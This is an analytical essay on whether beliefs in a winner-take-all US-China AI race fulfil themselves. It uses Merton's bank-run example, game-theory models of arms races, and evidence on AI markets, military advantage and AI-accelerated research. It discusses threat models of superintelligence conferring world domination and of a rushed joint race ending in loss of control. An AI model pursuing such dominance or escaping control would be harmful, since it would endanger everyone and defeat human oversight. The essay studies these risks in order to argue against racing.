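# Self-fulfilling beliefs in a winner-take-all AI race

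## What does it mean for a belief about AI to make itself true?

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. The American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and explained it with a story about a bank. The idea now comes up often in arguments about artificial intelligence. Many officials, executives and analysts say that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI and that the winner will gain a decisive, perhaps permanent, advantage. Critics reply that governments acting on this belief could produce the race, and possibly a war, whether or not it was accurate to begin with.

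In Merton's example, the fictional Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank holds enough cash to repay every depositor at once. Some customers withdraw their savings, others see the queue and join it, and by the second day the bank is ruined, though it would have survived for years without the rumour. Merton contrasted this with predictions about nature, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He also pointed out the unpleasant after-effect that whoever spread the rumour can cite the bank's failure as proof that they were right.

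In three sentences of the same article, he described how expecting a war can help bring it about. Two nations become convinced that war between them is "inevitable". Their representatives grow apart, each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and stocks of weapons and raw materials grow. Scholars of international relations call this kind of escalation a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. It can happen even when neither side wants to attack.

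Many beliefs have consequences without making themselves true. To identify the ones that do make themselves true, Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposes asking whether the outcome would have changed if the believer had believed something else. For AI, this means asking whether China would behave differently today if American officials had never thought of it as a competitor in a race. If it would behave the same, the officials' belief was a correct forecast but did not make itself true.

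Biggs adds a further condition, that at least some of the people involved must mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because other British drivers do, but they know this, so he does not count the rule of the road as a self-fulfilling belief. On this strict definition, two governments that both understood they were racing only because of each other would not count either. That seems too narrow for AI, where the danger would be just as great if everyone understood it. It is more useful to define a self-fulfilling belief as one that is false or unsettled when people first hold it and becomes true because they act on it. The definition includes unsettled beliefs because a government may not yet have decided what it wants from a technology that nobody has built. Biggs allows for such cases too. When police charge an unruly crowd and the crowd fights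 back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceful beforehand, but it may still be true that it would have gone home if the police had held off.

Biggs reviews the work of economic historians on American bank runs and finds good evidence that runs forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. This holds even for the Chicago panic of 1932, where Merton set his story. The banks that failed there already differed from those that survived, and large depositors, who knew more about the solvent banks' finances, left their money in them. So, with AI as with banks, it is easy to tell a convincing story of self-fulfilment about an event that had other causes, and good information can stop a self-fulfilling process before it does lasting damage.

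### What people believe about advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which the system must match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because capable AI could help design better AI, which could design better AI still. They call this an intelligence explosion, and it is one reason to think a lead of a few months could become enormous.

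In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the feared result a "decisive strategic advantage", which he defined as a technological or other lead sufficient for "complete world domination". If a small lead in AI did bring such an advantage, the race would be winner-take-all.

Within about a decade the idea travelled from philosophy into official documents and presidential posts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote several of the main statements in this record:

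- 2014: Bostrom's book raises the possibility that the first project to reach superintelligence could take over the world.
- 2017: Vladimir Putin says that the nation leading in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and China sets itself the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, recalls both and describes Putin's view as commonplace in the world's capitals.
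- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake.
- Later in 2024: the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.
- July 2025: the White House publishes an AI plan with "Winning the Race" in its title and calls an American and allied victory imperative.
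- 14 September 2026: Donald Trump posts "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while dismissing warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy". CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* sets the post beside a remark made the day before by Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, that rushed regulation would lose the race to China.

These people do not all claim the same thing. Trump's slogan doesn't specify what the winner wins. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing rarely use Bostrom's term; Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote instead of "robust military superiority", which is much less than world domination. The statements also don't show the speakers' motives, and a speaker with something to sell may benefit from the idea of a race.

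People began warning against describing AI development as a race soon after that description appeared. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, a conference paper written in November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race *narrative* as well as those of an actual race. They worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe the work that would encourage collaboration. Contributors to a set of Cambridge University essays have since gone further. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling.

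### Three beliefs that people run together

That last claim is too broad, because "the AI race" combines three beliefs, and human action does not affect them all in the same way.

The race belief is that a rival is already trying to reach advanced AI first and will not hold back. This is a belief about other people's intentions, which can change when they see what their rivals are doing. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how American AI companies tell the US government that whoever falls behind will face permanent subjugation. Chinese leaders hear this message too, and if they come to accept it, they have good reason either to catch up or to stop the technology altogether.

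Sources disagree about whether the race belief was false at the start. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction, since a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it far from clear that the two countries are racing, and warn that China may feel compelled to start if the narrative takes hold. China's 2017 goal of leading the industry by 2030 shows that it had ambitions of its own, but that goal is quite different from trying to reach AGI first whatever the consequences. It therefore seems fairer to call the belief unsettled than false.

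The expectation that conflict is coming can also make itself true, and more directly, because one side can start a war alone. A pre-emptive attack hits a rival who is about to strike, while a preventive attack hits one who isn't, to stop it from becoming stronger later. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage gives a motive for a preventive attack, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI for this reason. Werner writes that China might "pre-emptively" take Taiwan, the source of a large share of the world's advanced chips, out of fear of Western dominance in AI. In the terms used here, that would be a preventive attack. The attacker only has to believe that AGI would bring domination, so the war could happen even if that belief were wrong.

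The prize belief is that whoever reaches advanced AI first gains a decisive advantage. Its truth depends mostly on features of the technology that conviction in Washington or Beijing can't change: how quickly AI can improve itself, how easily a rival can copy it, and whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

There is a partial exception if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest, a decisive advantage may depend on the size of the lead rather than on crossing some threshold. In their example, a state at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. A government that believes in the prize might then spend so heavily, and do so much to slow its rival, that it opens a gap that would not otherwise have existed. This could make its belief somewhat truer. But the same behaviour gives the rival reason to spend more, steal the leader's models or sabotage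 its data centres, all of which shrink the gap. The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American breakthrough and doubts that there is a finish line.

Even if the prize belief is false, it makes the other two much more powerful. Biggs explains that people in a bank run act on mere rumour because they lose little by withdrawing their money needlessly but could lose everything by waiting too long. Suppose an official thinks that being overtaken in AI would be a hundred times worse than an unnecessary race, and that racing would prevent it. Any chance above one per cent that the rival is racing will then seem enough to justify racing too. But this calculation leaves out the dangers of the race itself, and it treats the chance that the rival is racing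 as fixed, when the official's decision to race may increase it.

### The four assumptions behind the case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most careful reconstruction of the argument they oppose. On their definition, an actor races to AGI when its decisions about the most advanced AI are driven mainly by the aim of getting there before others. Such an actor has two priorities, to avoid anything that slows its own development and to slow its competitors down. They find four assumptions behind the view that a state, most often the United States, ought to behave like this:

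1. It is technically feasible to build AGI, or something similarly powerful, soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Assumption 2 is the prize belief, and assumption 4 is essentially the race belief, extended to include future racing. Assumption 3 adds the fear, usually that an authoritarian state will permanently dominate the world. War is not on the list because the argument requires only a rival who might win.

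The two philosophers first grant all four assumptions and argue that racing would still be a mistake, because it raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. They then challenge assumptions 2 and 4. Their argument against the fourth involves self-fulfilling beliefs. They argue that no actor is certain to race, and that a state makes its opponents substantially less likely to race if it refrains. If it races instead, it may convince them that they must race too, and lead them to conclude wrongly that mutual restraint was never possible.

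This works only if the opponent could choose either to race or to hold back, since good behaviour won't sway an opponent that would race whatever anyone else did. If the opponent prefers joint restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other side to do the same, it is in what game theorists call a stag hunt, where beliefs can decide the outcome.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited three pieces of evidence that no race had begun by July 2025: governments had invested relatively little in cutting-edge AI, researchers moved freely between laboratories and countries, and companies had released many advanced models for anyone to download. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still saw nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips. This is decent evidence against a government-run race like the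 Manhattan Project. It is weaker evidence against a race that companies run with government encouragement, which might involve little public money and few state secrets.

### From expectation to apparent confirmation

Put together, the claim that race beliefs fulfil themselves describes a chain of five steps. Take two countries, A and B:

1. Officials in A expect B to race for a prize that only one of them can win.
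2. A changes its conduct. It might spend more, relax safety rules, keep research secret or cut off B's supply of chips.
3. Leaders in B interpret that conduct as a bid for dominance.
4. B responds by speeding up its own work, or by trying to stop A's.
5. Officials in A see the response and take it as confirmation of what they expected at the start.

The cycle then repeats, with the belief held more strongly. B can go through the same cycle at the same time. Werner describes a loop of this kind, in which each country's fearful actions confirm the other's worst suspicions.

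The chain can break at any step. Politicians in A may talk about a race but pass the same budgets and rules they would have passed anyway, so the belief changes nothing. B's leaders may think A's spending is commercial, or not believe talk of superintelligence. They may also be alarmed but lack the chips or money to respond.

The hardest case to judge is one in which every step seems to occur but B would have sped up anyway. From its own position, A's government can't tell whether its belief led B to speed up or only predicted that B would. Telling these apart requires evidence from B's side about whether its plans changed after A acted, whether the changes were a response to what A had done, and whether B's leaders gave A's conduct as their reason in private. Very little of that evidence is public while the rivalry continues.

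Merton also noted the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which is a prediction that fails because it changes people's behaviour. A forecast of a ruinous AI race could fail this way if it frightened both governments into restraint. The same forecast can help prevent a race or help cause one, depending on whether listeners take it to mean that the race can still be avoided or that it has already begun.

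## Does winning the AI market give a state decisive power over its rivals?

When Donald Trump posted that whoever wins AI wins, he could have meant that a company would win most of the customers for AI or that a state would gain the power to dominate other states. People call both contests winner-take-all, but the conditions that would let one seller dominate a market have little to do with those that would let one country dominate the world. There is fairly good evidence that the AI market isn't currently winner-take-all, but that evidence doesn't rule out one state gaining military dominance through AI.

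### The market for AI

A market tends towards a single winner when size gives a seller an advantage that smaller rivals can't match. The most familiar advantage is lower cost. If a company must spend a lot before its first sale (high fixed costs) and very little on each sale after that, its average cost per unit falls as it grows, so the biggest seller can undercut everyone else.

Training a frontier model costs a lot up front, and the accounts Anthropic published in October 2026, when it filed to go public, show costs falling relative to sales. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, against $1.16 billion a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure, the largest cost, came to $8.9 billion and grew far more slowly than revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive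 losses*. Anthropic's operating loss shrank from 184 per cent of revenue to 4 per cent.

So size helps, but there are two reasons to doubt that it helps enough to leave only one seller. First, an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing, but each answer from a model uses computing time, and compute still took about 55 cents of every dollar Anthropic earned. Second, models soon go out of date, so developers have to keep paying the fixed cost of building them. This keeps small companies out of the market, but it doesn't give any one of the large companies that can raise the money an advantage over the others.

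Network effects are a second possible advantage. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, but a chatbot gives its user much the same answer however many other people use it. A popular system may still benefit indirectly if programmers build their tools around it. This effect seems more important for chips than for models. One American company, Nvidia, dominates the most advanced chip designs.

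Data feedback would matter more for models. A popular model generates more records of what users want, which its developer can use to improve it and attract more users. If this effect were powerful, the leader should be hard to dislodge. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than fifty tests of AI ability into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after March 2023 and that no model since has led for much more than three months. Between February 2024 and mid-2026, the lead changed 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

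The count of 17 somewhat overstates the turnover because it includes cases in which a company overtook its own earlier model. In a newer tally, also based on Epoch's data, the website Globaia counts 12 times that the record has passed from one company to another since GPT-4. Some of the changes may also be noise. Epoch AI puts the recent rise of the best score at 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks, while its 90 per cent confidence interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, is nearly three points wide. Such noise would make the leader uncertain, but the contest would still be close. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist Brad DeLong argues that if the top model's edge has really shrunk from 26 to 6 per cent, the market is no longer winner-take-all. The percentages deserve little weight because the index has no natural zero.

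Customers might stay with one supplier even when a better model appears, if moving their data and retraining their staff would cost too much. The evidence for this is mixed. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent (Kahawatungu, *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, 2026), which means its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before. This may be because they are locked in or just because they like the product. Most of them pay by usage, which makes it easier to leave. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the company warned investors that large customers could cut their spending or stop.

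Prices are falling as well. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Anthropic charged $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). In November it released the stronger Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That is a 20 per cent cut per token, and because the new model is stronger, the price of a fixed level of ability fell by more than that, unless the model uses more tokens per task. On 17 November OpenAI took second place on the index with a new model. The next day Google released a slightly improved model that cost about 17 per cent less per task than its predecessor.

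The market looks split among a few large competing companies. Anthropic's rise is perhaps the best evidence against early lock-in, since its revenue was only $41 million in 2023, the year GPT-4 began its long lead. The market could still become more concentrated if training becomes so expensive that only one or two companies can raise enough money for it.

### What a decisive military advantage would require

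A state that wanted to dominate all its rivals through AI would need four things that don't appear anywhere in a company's accounts:

1. **A gap that lasts.** The leader must stay far enough ahead for long enough to use its advantage. A few months might be plenty if AI were improving explosively, and far too little if it were improving at an ordinary pace.
2. **Fielded forces.** A model that designs a better drone doesn't destroy anything. Someone has to build the drones, test them, supply them and train units to fight with them. Cyberattacks need less of this, which is one reason they feature so often in accounts of a sudden AI advantage.
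3. **A way round nuclear retaliation.** A rival that could still destroy several of the leader's cities after being attacked would remain very hard to coerce.
4. **The will to use it.** The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

All four requirements must be met, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being met, assuming the earlier ones had been, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24 per cent.

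People who take the prize belief seriously can reasonably reply that a large enough gap would make the next two requirements much easier to meet. Superintelligence might run the factories that produce the weapons, and might find a way no human strategist has thought of to disable an enemy's missiles. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large the gap could become, and how much superintelligence could achieve before the need for factories, experiments and fuel slows it down. The fourth requirement is different because it concerns what the leader wants. A rival can't be sure of that, so it may fear an advantage the leader would never use.

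None of this depends on whether the market has a single winner. The two outcomes can occur in any combination:

| Situation | Who wins the market? | Does a state gain decisive power? |
|---|---|---|
| One company sells most of the world's AI, while rival armies use models a few months older | That company | Probably not, since its rivals can field similar weapons and still retaliate |
| Several American companies undercut each other, but all are years ahead of anyone in China | Nobody | Possibly, if Washington can turn their models to military use |
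| A government laboratory builds a vastly better system and never sells it | Some other organisation, or nobody | Possibly, with no commercial success at all |
| One company automates its research, pulls away from everyone, and its government takes control of the result | That company | Possibly, and here the two kinds of winning go together |

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a race among a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers. Critics of the race often overlook that the first can be close while one country has a runaway lead in the second. If three American companies overtake each other every seven weeks, the United States stays ahead the whole time. Thin margins and frequent changes at the top show that no company has secured lasting control of the market, but they don't show how far China is behind. These comparisons also cover only models that companies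 have chosen to release, and the military claim may depend on unreleased ones.

### Why the best model may not be enough

Another objection to the military claim is based on how armies absorbed earlier technologies. Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving and finds uses throughout the economy, as steam power, electricity and the computer did. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that these technologies affect military strength more broadly and slowly than a single invention such as the aircraft carrier, and often indirectly, by making the economy more productive and better able to supply its forces. The states that gain most have a strong industrial base in the technology, including engineers and suppliers who know how to adapt it, which matters more than being home to the original inventor.

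Their main example is electricity, which changed warfare over decades through many separate uses, such as searchlights and ships' power systems. If AI follows the same pattern, a country could have the best model in the world and still lose ground to one that used a slightly worse model in more factories and military units. Dan Wang's advice, as quoted by the Lowy Institute, fits this view. He wants the United States to build more power plants, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI, and he warns that China might otherwise do better once computing power stops being the main bottleneck.

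The comparison with electricity is persuasive for AI systems that need people to work out how to use them, but weaker for superintelligence. Electricity spread slowly because people had to redesign factories and ships around it. An AI that matched skilled humans at most cognitive work could help with the equivalent redesign. Construction and earning generals' trust would still take time, so the delay might shrink a great deal without disappearing.

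Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, reaches a related conclusion about the current rivalry in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026). He divides the competition into several areas: the most advanced models, the chips and data centres that run them, influence over which technologies and standards the world adopts, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one doesn't guarantee a lead in the others. American companies make the most capable models and control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, against about 10 per cent for Chinese companies. But he thinks the difference between the best American and Chinese models is already marginal for many everyday tasks, such as translating documents or writing routine code.

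Kahl thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep their lead in advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread cheaper and slightly less capable systems around the world and do better at putting AI into machines and factories. He thinks this has become more likely since December 2025, when Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. A 2026 Brookings discussion described a similar division, with the United States ahead in software and China ahead in physical AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five races with China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the wider economy.

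This is a strong argument against treating the competition as a race with a single finish line, and the compute figures show how uneven the split is. But the argument doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. People who expect an intelligence explosion will reply that the lead in models matters more than all the others, because a sufficiently capable model could help its owner catch up in robots and factories. Whether they are right depends on how much AI can speed up its own development.

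### AI that speeds up AI research

Commercial and military winning are most closely connected through an intelligence explosion, which would begin with AI systems writing code and carrying out experiments. A company with many customers can afford more chips to run such systems. If rivals can't do the same, its commercial success could become a technical lead that grows even without further sales. A government that controlled the company would then have the large lead that the military claim depends on.

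The best public evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data over 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much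 of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, which may be easier to speed up than the rest of research. Employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the measured speed-up. Either they overestimate the benefit or much of their extra output does little for the final model. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop the trend, but reported, in a passage quoted by KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Outsiders can't check much of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*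 (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models were also rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

When AI progress speeds up, the leader's capability advantage can grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a rival reaches each level three months after the leader. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, the rival trails by 3.5 points. If the frontier rises twice as fast, the rival trails by 7. An intelligence explosion would produce domination only if progress became so fast that three months meant an enormous capability gap, or if the rival also fell further behind in time.

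There are reasons to expect the leader's advantage to grow. Automated research uses a lot of computing power, and American companies have about seven times as much as Chinese ones. A leader can also keep its best models to itself. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed. Public rankings could therefore stay close while the real gap widened.

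On the other hand, Anthropic's redactions suggest that rivals could copy at least some of what it has learned. The company told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", and its co-founder Sam McCandlish described the danger of giving others a "road map". METR's findings cover only one company, and they can't show whether the gap between the United States and China has grown. The findings make the first requirement for a decisive advantage more plausible than it was a year ago, but they don't change the nuclear problem.

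### From market share to national survival

Politicians and executives rarely distinguish winning the AI market from gaining decisive power over rival states. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* traces the idea of an AI race to "Western notions of winner-takes-all capitalism", and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 uses the language of business. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the plan's claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "reap broad economic and military benefits". The plan thus predicts military benefits from a commercial measure, the size of an ecosystem. Broad benefits are a fairly modest promise, but Kahl, who rejects the plan's premise, summarises it as "overwhelming" advantages.

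American chip policy has followed both meanings of winning. In May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, justified exporting advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia by the need "to win the AI race", as Kahl and Mitre recall in *The Real AI Race*. Kahl attributes the later decision to allow H200 sales to a belief that they would earn revenue and entrench American standards without endangering the American lead. Earning revenue and entrenching standards are sensible ways to win a market. The Biden administration had earlier tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* connects that strategy with the prize belief. If that belief is right, no amount of chip revenue could justify selling a rival the means to win the prize.

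Companies have commercial reasons to describe the AI race as a military contest. Werner argues that AI laboratories began to stress the danger from China partly to avoid restrictions and to strengthen their position at home. The meaning of "staying ahead" can also change without anyone planning it. For example, an executive might tell investors that the company must stay ahead of its competitors, and tell Congress that American companies must stay ahead of Chinese ones. A senator might repeat this as a need for America to stay ahead of China. A commentator might then add that the country's survival depends on it, even though nobody has explained how selling more AI would overcome a nuclear deterrent.

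## When does belief about a rival decide whether states race?

A state's belief that its rival will race can be self-fulfilling if the two are in a stag hunt, where each will hold back only if it expects the other to. A simple game shows when this is the case and how much trust the states need to avoid a race.

### A game with two states

Two states each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. Each number is the value one state places on an outcome. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

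| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best when both hold back. Racing alone is slightly worse, because the winner bears the expense and danger of a rushed project. If both race, each does worse still, and holding back while the rival races is the worst outcome.

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that estimates a 70 per cent chance of restraint by its rival should hold back, and one that estimates 60 per cent should race, even if the two governments want the same things.

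This is a stag hunt with two equilibria, one where both states restrain themselves and one where both race. In either case, neither state gains by changing only its own choice. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium occurs, so each state's expectations about the other can decide it.

Restraint loses the state 2 points if the rival races (0 instead of 2) and gains it 1 point if the rival is restrained (4 instead of 3). The threshold of 2/3 is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1). The threshold moves easily when one belief changes.

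If officials become convinced that a state that falls behind will be dominated forever, and so value restraining alone at −4, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. At a value of −100, it would be 99 per cent. It never reaches 100 per cent, so fear of losing can't by itself make racing the better choice against a rival that is certain to hold back. But as that fear grows, restraint soon requires more trust than governments usually have in each other.

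Beliefs about the rival no longer affect the outcome if both states are tempted to win. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, because each government would rather dominate the world than share it. Racing is now better whether the rival restrains itself (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, though joint restraint would give them 4 each. Trust doesn't help, since a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would still race.

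The belief that the winner will gain a decisive advantage can change the payoffs of both winning and losing, because such an advantage would be terrible for the loser and might be wonderful for the winner. Reassurance could still work on a government that only fears defeat, but not on one that wants to dominate.

The final case keeps the original payoffs, except that officials think a joint race is so likely to end in war or loss of control that it is worth 0, the same as restraining while the rival races. Racing is then worth 3*p* and restraint 4*p*, so restraint is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will restrain itself.

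If a joint race is even worse than being dominated, and winning alone is tempting, the game becomes chicken. With −1 for a joint race and 5 for racing alone, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to race. According to *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, expecting aggression makes a player more aggressive in a stag hunt but less aggressive in chicken. In chicken, the belief that a rival will race would therefore tend to be self-defeating, although each state would also have a reason to convince the other that it will race regardless.

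### Why states that prefer restraint may still race

The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took the stag hunt from a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and each would rather eat stag than rabbit. But if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others get nothing. A hunter may leave because he fears that another has misunderstood the plan, will give in to temptation, or doubts a third member of the group. Voicing this fear makes things worse because it gives the others a reason to doubt him.

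States have further problems that hunters don't. A government that is content today can't bind its successors, so even a rival with good intentions may be dangerous later. States also face the security dilemma, since even a navy built to guard a country's trade can threaten its neighbours.

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which corresponds to the 0 in the table, was the strongest driver of this dilemma. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does, but one that couldn't has to act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. His example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on the hydrogen bomb. Supporters thought catastrophe would be "all but certain" if the Russians got it first. The two sides could disagree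 about the programme even if they agreed on how likely the Soviets were to build the bomb, because they differed on how much harm a mistake would do.

The same disagreement affects AI. The American lead in computing power ought to let Washington wait for good evidence that China is racing before it responds. Belief in a winner-take-all prize removes most of that freedom to wait, because it implies that a delay of a few months could mean permanent defeat.

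Officials act on how vulnerable they feel and on the options they notice. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He did not mention the case where neither did. An official who leaves out joint restraint is likely to conclude that racing is sensible, even in a stag hunt.

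### How a few committed racers can undo restraint

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that two states can end up in an arms race even if both prefer restraint and each is nearly sure that the other does too. In the paper's model, each of two governments decides whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, including political and moral costs, but not its rival's. A government almost certainly prefers that neither side arm, but there is a small chance that its cost of arming is so low that it will arm whatever its rival does.

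These committed racers will certainly arm. Some other governments only slightly prefer not to arm, so the small chance of facing a committed racer is enough to make them arm too. This raises the chance that any given rival will arm, which persuades governments that were slightly more reluctant, and so on. Under certain conditions this continues until every kind of government arms, making an arms race certain however rare the committed racers are.

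The result depends on what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. Let *d* be the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, and let *F*(*c*) be the chance that the rival's cost of arming is no more than *c*. The condition holds if *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*. If a government expects every government with lower costs to arm, its expected loss from staying unarmed is then at least as large as its cost of arming. The condition holds if costs are spread evenly. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough, because a reluctant government can then reasonably expect not to face one.

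A hypothetical example, much simpler than their model, shows why the number of committed racers doesn't settle whether states race. Suppose each state restrains itself only if it expects the share of states that do so to reach its own threshold. (With just two states, the share can stand for the chance that the rival is the kind of government that restrains itself.) Thresholds are spread evenly from 0.3 to 1.1. Since the share can't exceed 1, the 12.5 per cent of states with thresholds above 1 will always race.

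Every state can work this out, so none should expect more than 0.875 of states to restrain themselves. That isn't enough for the states with thresholds between 0.875 and 1, so they race too, and the share that restrains itself falls to 0.72. This is too low for another group of states, so the share falls to 0.52, then 0.28, then 0. All the states end up racing, even though seven-eighths of them would have restrained themselves if they had expected every state to do so.

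If the thresholds are instead spread evenly from −0.4 to 1.2, 12.5 per cent of states still race unconditionally and the share of restrainers again starts at 0.875, but it then falls to 0.80, then 0.75, and settles at 2/3. A quarter of the states have thresholds of zero or below, so they restrain themselves whatever they expect. The other thresholds are also spread more thinly than in the first case, so when the expected share falls by one percentage point, only about 0.6 per cent of states switch from restraint to racing. In the first case 1.25 per cent switched, so each fall led to a larger one.

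The possibility that Beijing or Washington is committed to racing doesn't by itself make restraint hopeless. Whether restraint can work also depends on how many kinds of government are close to changing their minds about racing, which is much harder to find out.

Baliga and Sjöström add two reasons for optimism. First, the process starts only if both governments are uncertain about each other. If everyone knew one government's costs, and those costs weren't very low, there would be an equilibrium in which that government and nearly every kind of rival held back. Second, talking can help, even when messages are free to send and not binding. This is surprising because every government wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to claim to be peaceful.

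In their solution, governments with middling costs of arming send an aggressive message, while the toughest and the most peaceful both send a friendly one:

- If both messages are aggressive, neither side arms, because each has revealed that it isn't a committed racer.
- If the messages differ, both sides arm.
- If both are friendly, the peaceful governments hold back and the toughest arm.

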